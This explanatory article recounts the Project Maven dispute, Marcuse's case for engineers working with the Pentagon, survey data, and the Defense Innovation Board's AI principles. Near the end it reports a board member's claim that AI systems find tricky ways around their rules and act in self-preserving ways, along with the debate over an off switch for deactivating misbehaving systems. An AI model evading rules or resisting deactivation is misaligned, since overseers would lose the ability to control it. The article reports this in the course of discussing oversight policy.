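# Josh Marcuse on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley after Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

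## The Google protest over Project Maven and Marcuse's role at the Pentagon

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses machine learning to identify objects in drone and other video. Google was a contractor on the project. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Josh Marcuse was then executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the US secretary of defense. From June 2018 he argued in public that engineers should help make military AI safe, and that the Pentagon should earn their help by accepting clear limits.

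### How Project Maven worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the programme on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The armed forces had more drone video than their analysts could handle. Work wanted software to do part of this work, first in the campaign against Islamic State. He asked for algorithms that would detect and classify objects and alert the analyst.

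The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* covers a 2017 talk in which Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, described how the data was prepared. Government analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the data, and people labelled the objects in it. Developers could then train algorithms on the labelled footage to recognise the same kinds of object in new video. The first list of 38 object classes mainly reflected what the Pentagon needed to find in the fight against ISIS.

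The software went through drone video frame by frame and tagged objects it recognised, such as vehicles or people, on the screen. An analyst then judged whether each tag was right and whether it mattered, and used the tags to gather information and narrow the search for possible targets. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before.

Early results were poor. Katrina Manson, a reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the tags flickered on and off. The software assessed each still image separately, so it could find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Operators in Somalia, where the team first fielded the algorithms, soon stopped using them. They resumed with a specialist's help, and during one raid the software spotted a person in the bushes whom the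 human screeners had missed. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, spoke to people who knew the partly classified programme and reported that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. In 2017 Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". These accounts describe what the software did at the time but leave open how its output was used. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that some drones relied on this kind of image analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Officials had said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but in 2026 Manson told Hendrix that her reporting showed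 targeting had been the intention. If she is right, the assurances of 2018 were accurate about the early software but misleading about the programme's purpose.

### Google's contract and what it was worth

Google entered its contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, later played down the work in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), calling it a limited contract for "low-res object identification" with the overall aim of saving lives. Cukor had larger hopes. According to Manson, he saw Google as the best team in the world and wanted it to provide both the recognition algorithms and a display that would work as a kind of Google Earth for war.

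Few people at Google knew about any of this. The company worked through an intermediary, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. In emails from that September, which The Intercept made public in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried about press stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black of the defence sales team warned that the project would come out eventually and asked whether it would be better to announce it on the company's own terms, but Google did not announce it.

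The published sums differ widely, mostly because they measure different things:

- **$9 million** is the value of Google's contract as Greene gave it to employees after the news broke.
- **$15 million** is Google's share over 18 months according to Black's email, out of a total deal of $25 million to $30 million.
- **About $70 million** is the cost of the whole programme in 2017, as the Center for Public Integrity reported it. Google was one of several companies involved.
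- **$250 million a year** is a forecast from the same email. The Intercept read it as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording, that "spend is budgeted" at that level as the programme grows, could also refer to the programme as a whole.

Only the first two figures, $9 million and $15 million, conflict. The difference remains unexplained because a Google spokeswoman declined to discuss the emails. Either sum was small for Google. The executives were interested in what might follow, since Black described Maven as directly related to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, where a single contract, known as JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

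### The employees' letter

News of the project spread on an internal mailing list at the end of February 2018. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public on 6 March. Google replied that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", and Greene assured staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons.

Those assurances did not satisfy the critics. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. The count had risen to more than 4,000 in May, according to Klare in *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*. About a dozen employees resigned.

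Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text of the employees' letter, which opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The employees demand that Google cancel Project Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology.

The signatories answered that Greene's assurance excluded only a narrow set of uses. They argued that Google was building the technology for the military, and that once the military had it, the military could easily use it to help fly drones or launch weapons. They held that a company cannot hand moral responsibility for its technology to a third party, and that helping with military surveillance, with "potentially lethal outcomes", was unacceptable. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand,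 make it harder to recruit, and reduce public trust in the company at a time when people already feared biased and weaponised AI. They did not think Microsoft and Amazon's participation excused Google's, because they believed Google's history and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart.

The Pentagon's point that the software did not choose targets therefore does little to answer the letter, because the employees had not claimed that it did. They objected to what the Pentagon could do with the technology after delivery, which raises the question of who could check its conduct. The letter's two demands amounted to a complete exit from this kind of work and left no room for a version of the project with safeguards, though some signatories may have been open to one.

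### What Google gave up

On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane described the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion. Ignatius wrote in his newspaper column *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers* that many of Google's leading AI researchers had feared the contract was a first step towards using AI in advanced weapons, and that their opposition influenced Pichai most. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google did not promise that day to refuse other military AI contracts.

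Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which it has since revised. The 2018 text sets out seven objectives. AI should:

1. be socially beneficial
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
3. be built and tested for safety
4. be accountable to people
5. incorporate privacy protections
6. meet high scientific standards
7. be available for uses that accord with the other principles.

In a second list, Google named four kinds of application it would not pursue. The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second was weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The third was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and the fourth was technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and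 human rights. Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other fields, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This was less than the employees had asked for. They wanted a ban on "warfare technology", a phrase that would cover a system for analysing drone video. Google's weapons exclusion depends on a technology's principal purpose, and does not obviously cover software for tagging objects on an analyst's screen. Greene treated Maven separately, writing in a single post that Google would honour its existing contract for the project but seek no further ones.

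The work therefore continued for another nine months. When the contract ended in March 2019, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without its AI services. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, saw this as a hedge on Google's promise to leave. The protest ended Google's development of the system, but the military still had Google's algorithms. Kraus writes that they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

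### The Pentagon's reaction

The June announcement caused frustration, distress and some anger inside the Pentagon, five people familiar with the discussions told the Center for Public Integrity. Officials believed that the best AI engineers worked at the big technology companies, and they feared losing access to them. The $70 million involved was too small a part of the department's budget of about $600 billion to explain the reaction, and more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over the work.

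On 28 June an internal memo was sent to roughly 50 defence officials. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," it read, and it warned that the United States would not compete effectively against its adversaries without winning the "hearts and minds" of key supporters. The Center for Public Integrity did not name the memo's author, and there is no basis for attributing it to Marcuse. The memo's language presents the loss of Google as a failure of persuasion. That explanation is partly right, since Ignatius recounts that both the company and the department had kept quiet about the project and that employees felt misled. But it fits the letter less well, because the signatories had objected to the work itself. At a Defense News round table in November 2018, Marcuse warned against treating the matter as simply a public relations problem.

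Other officials were blunter, and some called Google unpatriotic for exploring a censored search engine for China while declining to renew a contract with its own country's military. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint publicly that November. Appeals to nationality had limited effect. One unnamed Pentagon official told Ignatius about an attempt to persuade a leading AI engineer that the US Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent abuses. The engineer replied that these safeguards meant little to him because he was not a US citizen.

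In late June the department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its AI work, with humanitarian missions as the first focus. It chose Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, to run the center. The department also asked the Defense Innovation Board to review the ethics of military AI, and Marcuse managed that review.

### The Defense Innovation Board and Marcuse's office

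Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, founded the board in 2016 to bring the technology industry's practices into the Pentagon. As a federal advisory committee, it can recommend changes to the secretary but cannot order them. Defense One's *Defense Innovation Board Director Moves to Google* credits its advice with shaping the JEDI project and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

Google was well represented on it. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had led the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until shortly before the protest. Another member, Milo Medin, was a Google vice-president. In a report on one of the quarterly meetings, Ferdinando lists them with others, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the geneticist Eric Lander and the retired admiral William McRaven.

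The board did not run Maven, which had its own chain of command and reported to the deputy secretary of defense. However, Common Dreams (2018) relayed Gizmodo's finding, from meeting minutes, that "some members of the Board's teams" belonged to a steering group that could give Maven rapid input. The members are not identified in that phrase, so it is not evidence that Schmidt, Medin or Marcuse took part. Still, the board had some connection to Maven when the department later asked it to propose ethical rules.

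Marcuse was executive director of the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, when he left for a job at Google. He had previously been a senior adviser on innovation in the Pentagon's policy office, according to an official biography from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. He ran the board's work but had no vote in its decisions. The minutes of July 2017 list eight voting members as present and put Marcuse among the non-voting staff (Defense Innovation Board, 2017). Those of October 2019, when the board proposed its principles for military AI, list twelve voting members and again put him among the non-voting staff, as executive director (Defense Innovation Board, 2019). At a meeting in March 2020, the members debated and voted on a recommendation, while Marcuse closed the public comment period and summed up (Defense Innovation Board, 2020). When he spoke to engineers or reporters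 about what the Pentagon ought to do, he spoke as the official who organised the board's inquiries. The members made the recommendations, and the department decided whether to adopt them.

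## Why Marcuse wanted engineers to work with the Pentagon

Marcuse made his case on a panel at the Defense One Tech Summit in Washington on 26 June 2018, less than four weeks after Google told staff it would leave Project Maven. Earlier that day Robert Work, who had set up Maven and since left the government, accused Google's employees of putting lives at risk. Marcuse shared Work's worry about rival powers, but asked the engineers to help rather than blaming them.

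### Work's charge

Work thought the employees had considered only their fear that Maven's output might one day contribute to a death. He answered that it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from attack, MeriTalk reported, and said the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". In economics, a moral hazard arises when people take risks whose consequences fall on someone else. Work seems to have meant something similar, that the engineers would keep their distance from killing while soldiers and civilians faced the danger of doing without the software.

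He also thought Maven was a poor target for a protest. According to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018), he said it was supposed to be the "least objectionable" AI project the department could take on. Three teams of seven people, working constantly, could get through only about 15 per cent of the video. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that he called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot" because people would review the data before any strike.

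Work conceded that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot", although officials had said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting. His figure of 500 was an illustration, and the reports of his speech contain no estimate of how many lives the software would save. Two members of Marcuse's panel doubted that lives saved was a good measure. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that counting "lives saved" hid the later effects of a technology, including its spread to other countries through multinational companies. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, asked how anyone would count the lives saved by avoiding an action.

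Work also complained that Google had opened an AI centre in China in 2017 and that he had seen no objection from employees. He expected the centre's work to reach the Chinese military. His charge that employees objected selectively soon looked weaker. By early 2019 Google had retreated from its censored search engine for China, which Ignatius attributed to another employee protest, though the search engine and the AI centre were separate projects.

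### Marcuse's reply

Marcuse expected rivals to use AI in war and to "fight at AI speed". He did not want American forces to arrive with "a dumb weapon on a smart battlefield", MeriTalk reported. He concluded that democracies needed military AI of their own. He had just returned from a meeting with NATO allies, and he said countries that respect human rights, privacy and civil liberty had to defend themselves against "adversaries or competitors who see the world very differently". He wanted the debate to move beyond how the military would use one weapon system to how such countries would use AI to compete with others that did not share their values.

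Marcuse said that engineers who objected to the Pentagon's approach should be "active participants" in making sure that ethics and safety came first, as they had with every other weapon system. Defense One quoted him as saying that "we" had applied international and humanitarian law under the sea and in the air, and would keep applying it in cyberspace. He accepted that AI was dangerous, and said the Pentagon wanted to use it safely and needed the companies' help to do so.

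Marcuse also argued that there was "a huge risk of inaction," because troops might go into battle without the right technology. Work had made much the same point against Google's staff, but Marcuse aimed it mainly at officials in Washington.

### His criticism of the Pentagon

The Defense Department was slow to adopt technology that already existed, which Marcuse called an "innovation adoption problem". He said the department had no shortage of inventions, since its research had given Silicon Valley much of its foundation. Commercial firms released products in a fraction of the time the department needed to write a requirement, the document that sets out what a new system must do.

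Marcuse blamed part of the delay on how officials handled risk. An official who avoids an untried system also avoids a hard question in Congress or a budget cut, but the danger passes to troops, who have to fight without the system. Marcuse called this "shipping risk from the cubicle to the foxhole". Trajectory Magazine's *The DoD-Silicon Valley Culture Divide* adds that he wanted the department to change its approach to prototypes, pilot programmes and failure. He also wanted it to have a modern commercial cloud for developing software.

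His point about hidden risk is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his invitation to the engineers. Safety work takes time, and officials under pressure to adopt software faster have less time for testing. Maven's error-prone early software illustrates the problem. Unreliable software also endangers troops and any civilians it misidentifies. In his reported remarks on risk, Marcuse mentions only the troops.

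He returned to the department's failings in November 2018, at a round table in California. He said that an organisation that wants to compete in technology must be a place where technically skilled people want to work, or "they won't come to work for you". According to Defense News, he thought people were put off by doubts about whether a change of career would be worth it, whether they could achieve anything meaningful, and whether the bureaucracy would let them. He said people would queue around the block if the department could settle those doubts.

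Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, recalled intelligence staff who left because they worked in a windowless basement without their phones, under managers who did not understand their work. Stephens himself had failed to get a waiver for his noise-cancelling headphones and had to use foam earplugs. Adam Furtado, who ran an Air Force software lab in Boston, said he could not ask people to take a $30,000 pay cut and be unhappy as well.

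These complaints suggest that the rift had causes other than conscience. Olney (2019) argued this outright in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*. Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, give it only partial support. They compared the language of official documents from both sides and found that the two differed most in their sense of duty, and also differed widely on hierarchy. Less bureaucracy might narrow the gap on hierarchy, but it would do little about different ideas of duty.

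### Whether taking part gives engineers influence

Google's employees had objected to what the military could do with their technology after delivery. Marcuse's invitation addresses that objection only if engineers who take part get a say in how the technology is used as well as how it is designed.

An engineer on a project can press for better data, more testing and clearer warnings of error, but the department decides whether and how to use the software. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that the department must obey the law of armed conflict and review an AI application before authorising its use. These duties do not bind the companies that build and sell the software. Marcuse was right that law governs older weapons too, but the armed forces are responsible for applying it, and a contractor's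 engineers have no formal part in that.

Research on software engineers gives further grounds for doubt. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, held back by personal insecurity and their organisations' incentives. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, adds that engineers' concerns were typically about how others would use a technology, which the engineers had little influence over.

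In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes a similar experience at Google's AI laboratory, where he tried to stop the company's later AI deal with the Pentagon. He lobbied senior figures and proposed a framework, without success, and Google signed the deal. This is one man's account. Turner was also trying to change Google's decision, whereas Marcuse wanted engineers to work on safety with the Pentagon itself.

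Employees who refused to work on Maven still influenced the Pentagon's plans. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the Pentagon ordered its ethics review partly to soften opposition among AI engineers. Officials had also been discussing whether to tell the military's own weapons engineers more clearly that policy did not ban autonomy in weapons, but the dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least for a time. But the employees had this influence only because the Pentagon still hoped to win them over. If officials had expected every engineer to refuse for good, they would have had little reason to offer terms.

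Pivotal, a software company with about 3,000 staff, tried a compromise. Its chief executive met every week with employees who had concerns about a programme, explained why the company was involved, and offered to move them to non-military work. This respected employees' consciences but left the military project unchanged. Siobhan McFeeney, a vice-president, told the November round table that employees who stayed on defence projects were enthusiastic about them, Defense News reported.

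Chris Lynch, a former technology entrepreneur who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, made a different argument against refusal. He told the Center for Public Integrity that if engineers turned down Maven, the military would still use AI but would rely on lesser experts, who would build "a far less capable product". He said the resulting mistakes might endanger young men and women.

Lynch was probably right that the work would continue, since defence firms had offered to take it over. His argument should matter to an engineer who accepts the mission and worries about errors. It is much weaker for someone who thinks the mission is wrong, because if that person is right, a more capable product would do more harm. It also implies that the best engineers are hard to replace, which gives them good reason to set conditions before they agree to help.

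### Rivalry with China and the appeal to American values

If rivals will use AI in war, the United States has a reason to develop some military AI, but this does not make every use acceptable. Marcuse justified the competition on the grounds that democracies respect privacy and civil liberty, so a system that violated them would weaken his own case for competing. He wanted to get beyond the question of how the military would use a particular system, but his argument still depends on the answer.

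The appeal to shared values also has to reach people who are not American. Lisa Hill, chief of operations at Arceo, told the round table that Silicon Valley had "every kind of people and language", and that a call to work for America against China or Russia would not resonate. Hawk Carlisle, a retired Air Force general who headed a defence industry association, suggested talking about defending the democratic world order instead. In June, Marcuse had already spoken of allies and democracies as well as the United States.

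That version gives a foreign engineer a reason to care who wins, but it leaves out how the United States will treat people its constitution does not protect, which was the difficulty for the engineer in Ignatius's column. He would need to hear about limits that apply to people of any nationality.

### How common refusal was

Captain Sean Heritage, acting head of the Pentagon's innovation office in Silicon Valley, told the June summit that the objections in the press were "small in number". Four surveys allow a rough check of that claim. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging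 Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The research organisation RAND surveyed software engineers for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, and CSET later compared RAND's results with its own. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed computer science students.

| Survey | Date | People surveyed | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Machine-learning researchers in many countries | 524 | 17% |
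| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI professionals at companies in six US cities | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | 2021 | Engineers at Silicon Valley firms and defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science universities | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Published 2026 | Computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the US | 129 | Not given |

Only Zhang and colleagues asked about Google's decision. Among their respondents, 59 per cent supported the withdrawal from Maven and 9 per cent opposed it. Views on military work varied with its purpose. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took on such weapons. Their answers did not commit them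 to resigning, and Maven was not an autonomous weapon. About a dozen people resigned from Google over the project.

The CSET survey found milder attitudes. When Aiken and colleagues asked about Pentagon-funded AI work in general, 38 per cent of respondents were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and less than a quarter negative. In an experiment, each respondent also imagined that their employer might bid for one hypothetical contract. For software to predict extreme weather, 86 per cent were willing to work on a project for US disaster relief and 81 per cent on one with allies. For augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle, 42 per cent were willing. Each version had only 19 to 27 respondents, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between relief work and combat is large. Across all the contracts, few people considered resigning or protesting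 in public. Those who disliked a project more often said they would avoid it or raise concerns with a superior.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because an engineer can be neutral about Pentagon work as a whole and still think Google was right to leave Maven. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed an international and more academic group, while 81 per cent of the CSET respondents who gave their citizenship were American. The CSET survey therefore provides little evidence about the foreign engineers Hill had in mind.

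Aiken and colleagues' survey also helps to separate Marcuse's explanation of the hiring problem from the moral one. People who felt positive about Pentagon work tended to complain about security clearances and poor resources. Only 6 per cent of those who felt negative chose these drawbacks, while most objected to how the department might use their work. Better working conditions would therefore appeal mainly to people who were already willing. A growing foreign threat would make 40 per cent of the positive group more willing, but only 9 per cent of the negative group. Over half of those asked said that the Pentagon's AI principles, adopted shortly before the survey, made no difference to their willingness, and almost all the others said the principles made them more willing.

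RAND presented engineers with scenarios for military AI that varied in distance from the fighting, the damage caused and the degree of human supervision. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as disaster relief, financial audits and the interception of unmanned weapons, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. More than three-quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats, ExecutiveGov reported, and nearly 90 per cent of participants thought military force justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, cites RAND findings that most accepted the Pentagon's basic mission.

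The low response rates are a reason for caution, because people who distrust the military may have ignored the surveys. RAND's invitation told recipients that the Defense Department was paying for the study and would have access to the responses. But when Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or national security, it made no discernible difference to the response rate.

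The survey of students suggests that many still have no objection to military work. Among 90 respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 48 per cent had no concern about military use of their labour, while 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Across the whole sample, ethics ranked last among the listed considerations in choosing a job, below pay and location. Several students argued that someone else would do the work if they refused, which resembles Lynch's argument. A few engineers still leave over the issue. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, had resigned over its military contracts. Students who worried about military work may have underestimated how many others did too. Respondents guessed that only 17 per cent of people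 in their field shared that concern, a little over half the proportion who reported it themselves.

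## Marcuse's case for limits and the principles the Pentagon adopted

In June 2018 Marcuse asked engineers to help make military AI safe. At the Defense News round table that November, and in an interview the Center for Public Integrity published in December, he argued that the Pentagon would have to offer them limits they could believe in in return, because American engineers are free to refuse military work.

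### Better wording or real limits

Trae Stephens of Anduril told the round table that opinion in Silicon Valley followed a bell curve, with a few people who would never work with the Pentagon, a few who were keen to, and a "huge group" in between. For that group, he said, "semantics matter a lot", and the department put them off with words such as "lethality". He gave the example of a targeting program that the Pentagon called the Android Tactical Assault Kit. The Department of Homeland Security used it under the name Android Team Awareness Kit, and he said everyone was happy to work with that version. Defense News reported that most people in the room agreed with him.

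Marcuse said the protesting engineers "can see right through these things". They feared that the department would present a system as humanitarian assistance and then use it for targeting or to violate people's privacy, and he said they "know how these technologies evolve".

The department's own plans gave them some grounds for this. In April 2019 a Pentagon lawyer, Charles Allen, cited the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's work on adapting Maven to help first responders identify objects in wildfires and hurricanes (C4ISRNET, 2019). That was a good use of the software, but it also confirmed that the same technology could serve both disaster relief and drone surveillance. A friendlier name would not help an engineer predict how it would be used next. The CSET survey also supports Marcuse's view, since the respondents who disliked Pentagon work mostly worried about how the work would be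 used.

### What Marcuse offered

In the December interview Marcuse called the critics' concerns "really valid and legitimate". He said the department has legal authority to commit violence, wage war and, in some circumstances, invade people's privacy. In June he had cited the military's record of applying the law as reassurance. He now accepted that some of what worried the engineers was legal, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

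Marcuse said the review of AI ethics had to involve "looking in the mirror and being willing to impose some constraints". Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that China could conscript experts for military work, whereas the United States had to attract them. "They have to choose to work with us," Marcuse said, so the department needed to offer "a meaningful, verifiable commitment". He said "we will lose" without "an ethics-first approach", in remarks that C4ISRNET published in January 2019 and that the law firm Holland & Knight quotes in *Caught in the Middle With AI*.

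Much of this argument depends on the word "verifiable", but Marcuse did not explain who would do the verifying. He was also somewhat unclear about what he wanted to promise. Taken literally, the commitment was that engineers would find "real opportunities" to work with the Pentagon and feel confident that "they're the good guys". The department could meet that commitment by setting aside some agreeable projects. His remark about constraints suggests he also meant limits on what the department itself would do.

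Marcuse said the military was "not going to sit on the sidelines" while AI changed warfare, because that would be unfair to the public, the troops and America's allies. He also did not expect the board to try to change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

The directive, issued in 2012, requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It does not define "appropriate", and officials said the phrase caused confusion inside the Pentagon. American diplomats defended the wording at a United Nations weapons meeting in 2016. They argued that no single standard could fit every weapon, because the right level of judgment depends on factors like the weapon's function, the operator's controls and how close civilians are.

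The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must review any weapon whose computer could initiate deadly action before the department buys it, but by December 2018 they had never done so. Leaving the directive alone therefore kept lethal autonomous weapons, the use of AI that researchers opposed most strongly, largely outside Marcuse's bargain.

PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* noted that the directive did not address broader uses of AI. Those uses, which included software like Maven's, were left for new principles to cover.

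### The consultation

The department asked the board for principles in July 2018. The review was meant to take about nine months but took 15. Marcuse had said the board was seeking out critics of the military's role in AI, and the list of participants supports this. It includes Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies AI in warfare, and an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Fei-Fei Li, who had worried in 2017 about press coverage of Google's Maven contract, attended as a Stanford professor. Heather Roff, who had questioned the "lives saved" argument on Marcuse's panel in June 2018, joined the project as its outside expert and helped write the report.

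The board met experts in private at three universities in 2019:

- **Harvard**, 22 January. The board had to cancel the public session because a government shutdown stopped it from publishing the required notice. Ignatius heard from a participant that the private discussion was "occasionally sharp".
- **Carnegie Mellon**, 13 March, with a public session the next day.
- **Stanford**, 26 April, with a public session the day before.

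The Defense Innovation Board also received almost 200 pages of written comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized the draft, and the board tested it in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. According to the supporting document to the board's *AI Principles*, the officers' comments helped the board avoid "compromising mission effectiveness".

Allen opened the public session at Stanford by making the department's case. He said that using a technology is more ethical than not using it if it advances universal values such as the protection of civilians. Maven could help analysts search more data, and better recognition could make the use of force more accurate.

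Kosmyna replied that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", because it is unclear whether the programmer, the commander or the machine would be responsible for a wrongful killing. She also thought semi-autonomous systems could deliver the promised accuracy. Suchman argued that a weapon may hit its target more precisely, but someone still has to decide correctly that the target is a lawful combatant, a distinction Allen's argument had missed. Her point applies directly to Maven, whose software could tag people without identifying them.

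Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried about systems encountering conditions unlike those they have processed before. She imagined a navigation system that steers vehicles into foreign territory and starts an unintended conflict. She said policymakers should work closely with the people who build the technology rather than rely on imperfect checks. Her argument was close to Marcuse's case for taking part, but Askell told the session that many AI researchers were uneasy about harmful uses of their work, VentureBeat reported.

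Some of the proposals would have let outsiders check on the department. According to VentureBeat, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that submitted *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019), wanted a central register of the military's autonomous systems, overseen by the Inspector General and congressional committees. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019), Lydia Kostopoulos, a former employee of the National Defense University, suggested using the department's existing fraud and waste hotline to report ethical concerns about AI. Neither idea is among the 12 recommendations the board attached to its principles.

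### The vote and the off switch

The board cut a list of 25 draft principles to five and met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019 to vote on them. Most of the debate concerned what the minutes call the "off switch question". Danny Hillis, a computer scientist, said AI systems could evolve behaviour that was hard for their designers to predict. He said he had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them" and that some of this behaviour was "kind of self-preserving", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

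The draft required the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaved in unintended ways. After the debate, the board changed this to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), Milo Medin of Google told reporters that the draft already allowed a person to do this, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin thought ordinary software with fixed rules, or a hardware cut-out, could supervise a less predictable AI system.

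The amendment did less than Hillis's argument might suggest, because the wording "human or automated" would allow a system with only an automatic cut-out. The Arms Control Association had asked for a firmer requirement that weapons disarm themselves or return to base if they lose contact with their operators.

According to a footnote in the supporting document, the board did not go further because the department already uses systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". Marcuse had said the review had to be about a willingness to accept constraints.

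The members then unanimously approved the principles, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Marcuse introduced the meeting and moderated the public comments.

### What the department changed

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020. The table compares the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* with the official text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

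| Principle | The board's proposal in plain words | Main changes by the department |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for how AI is developed and used, and for its outcomes. | Replaced "human beings" with "DoD personnel", added "care" and removed "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. | Replaced "avoid" with "minimize" and removed the mention of harm to persons |
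| Traceable | Technical experts understand how a system works, and can audit its methods, data and design. | Replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. | Replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" |
| Governable | A system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic process can switch it off if it misbehaves. | Removed "human or automated" and "escalatory" |

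The department also replaced the board's "should" with "will", which makes the text sound more binding. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the "spirit and intent" remained. He considered "relevant personnel" a broader term than "technical experts", according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The broader term would presumably include operators and commanders.

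In the passage on switching systems off, the lawyers largely restored the wording that the board had used before amending it for Hillis. The department must still be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour, but the text no longer mentions a human. This undid the only change to come out of the board's longest argument about the principles, though the practical loss is small because the board's wording had not required a human either.

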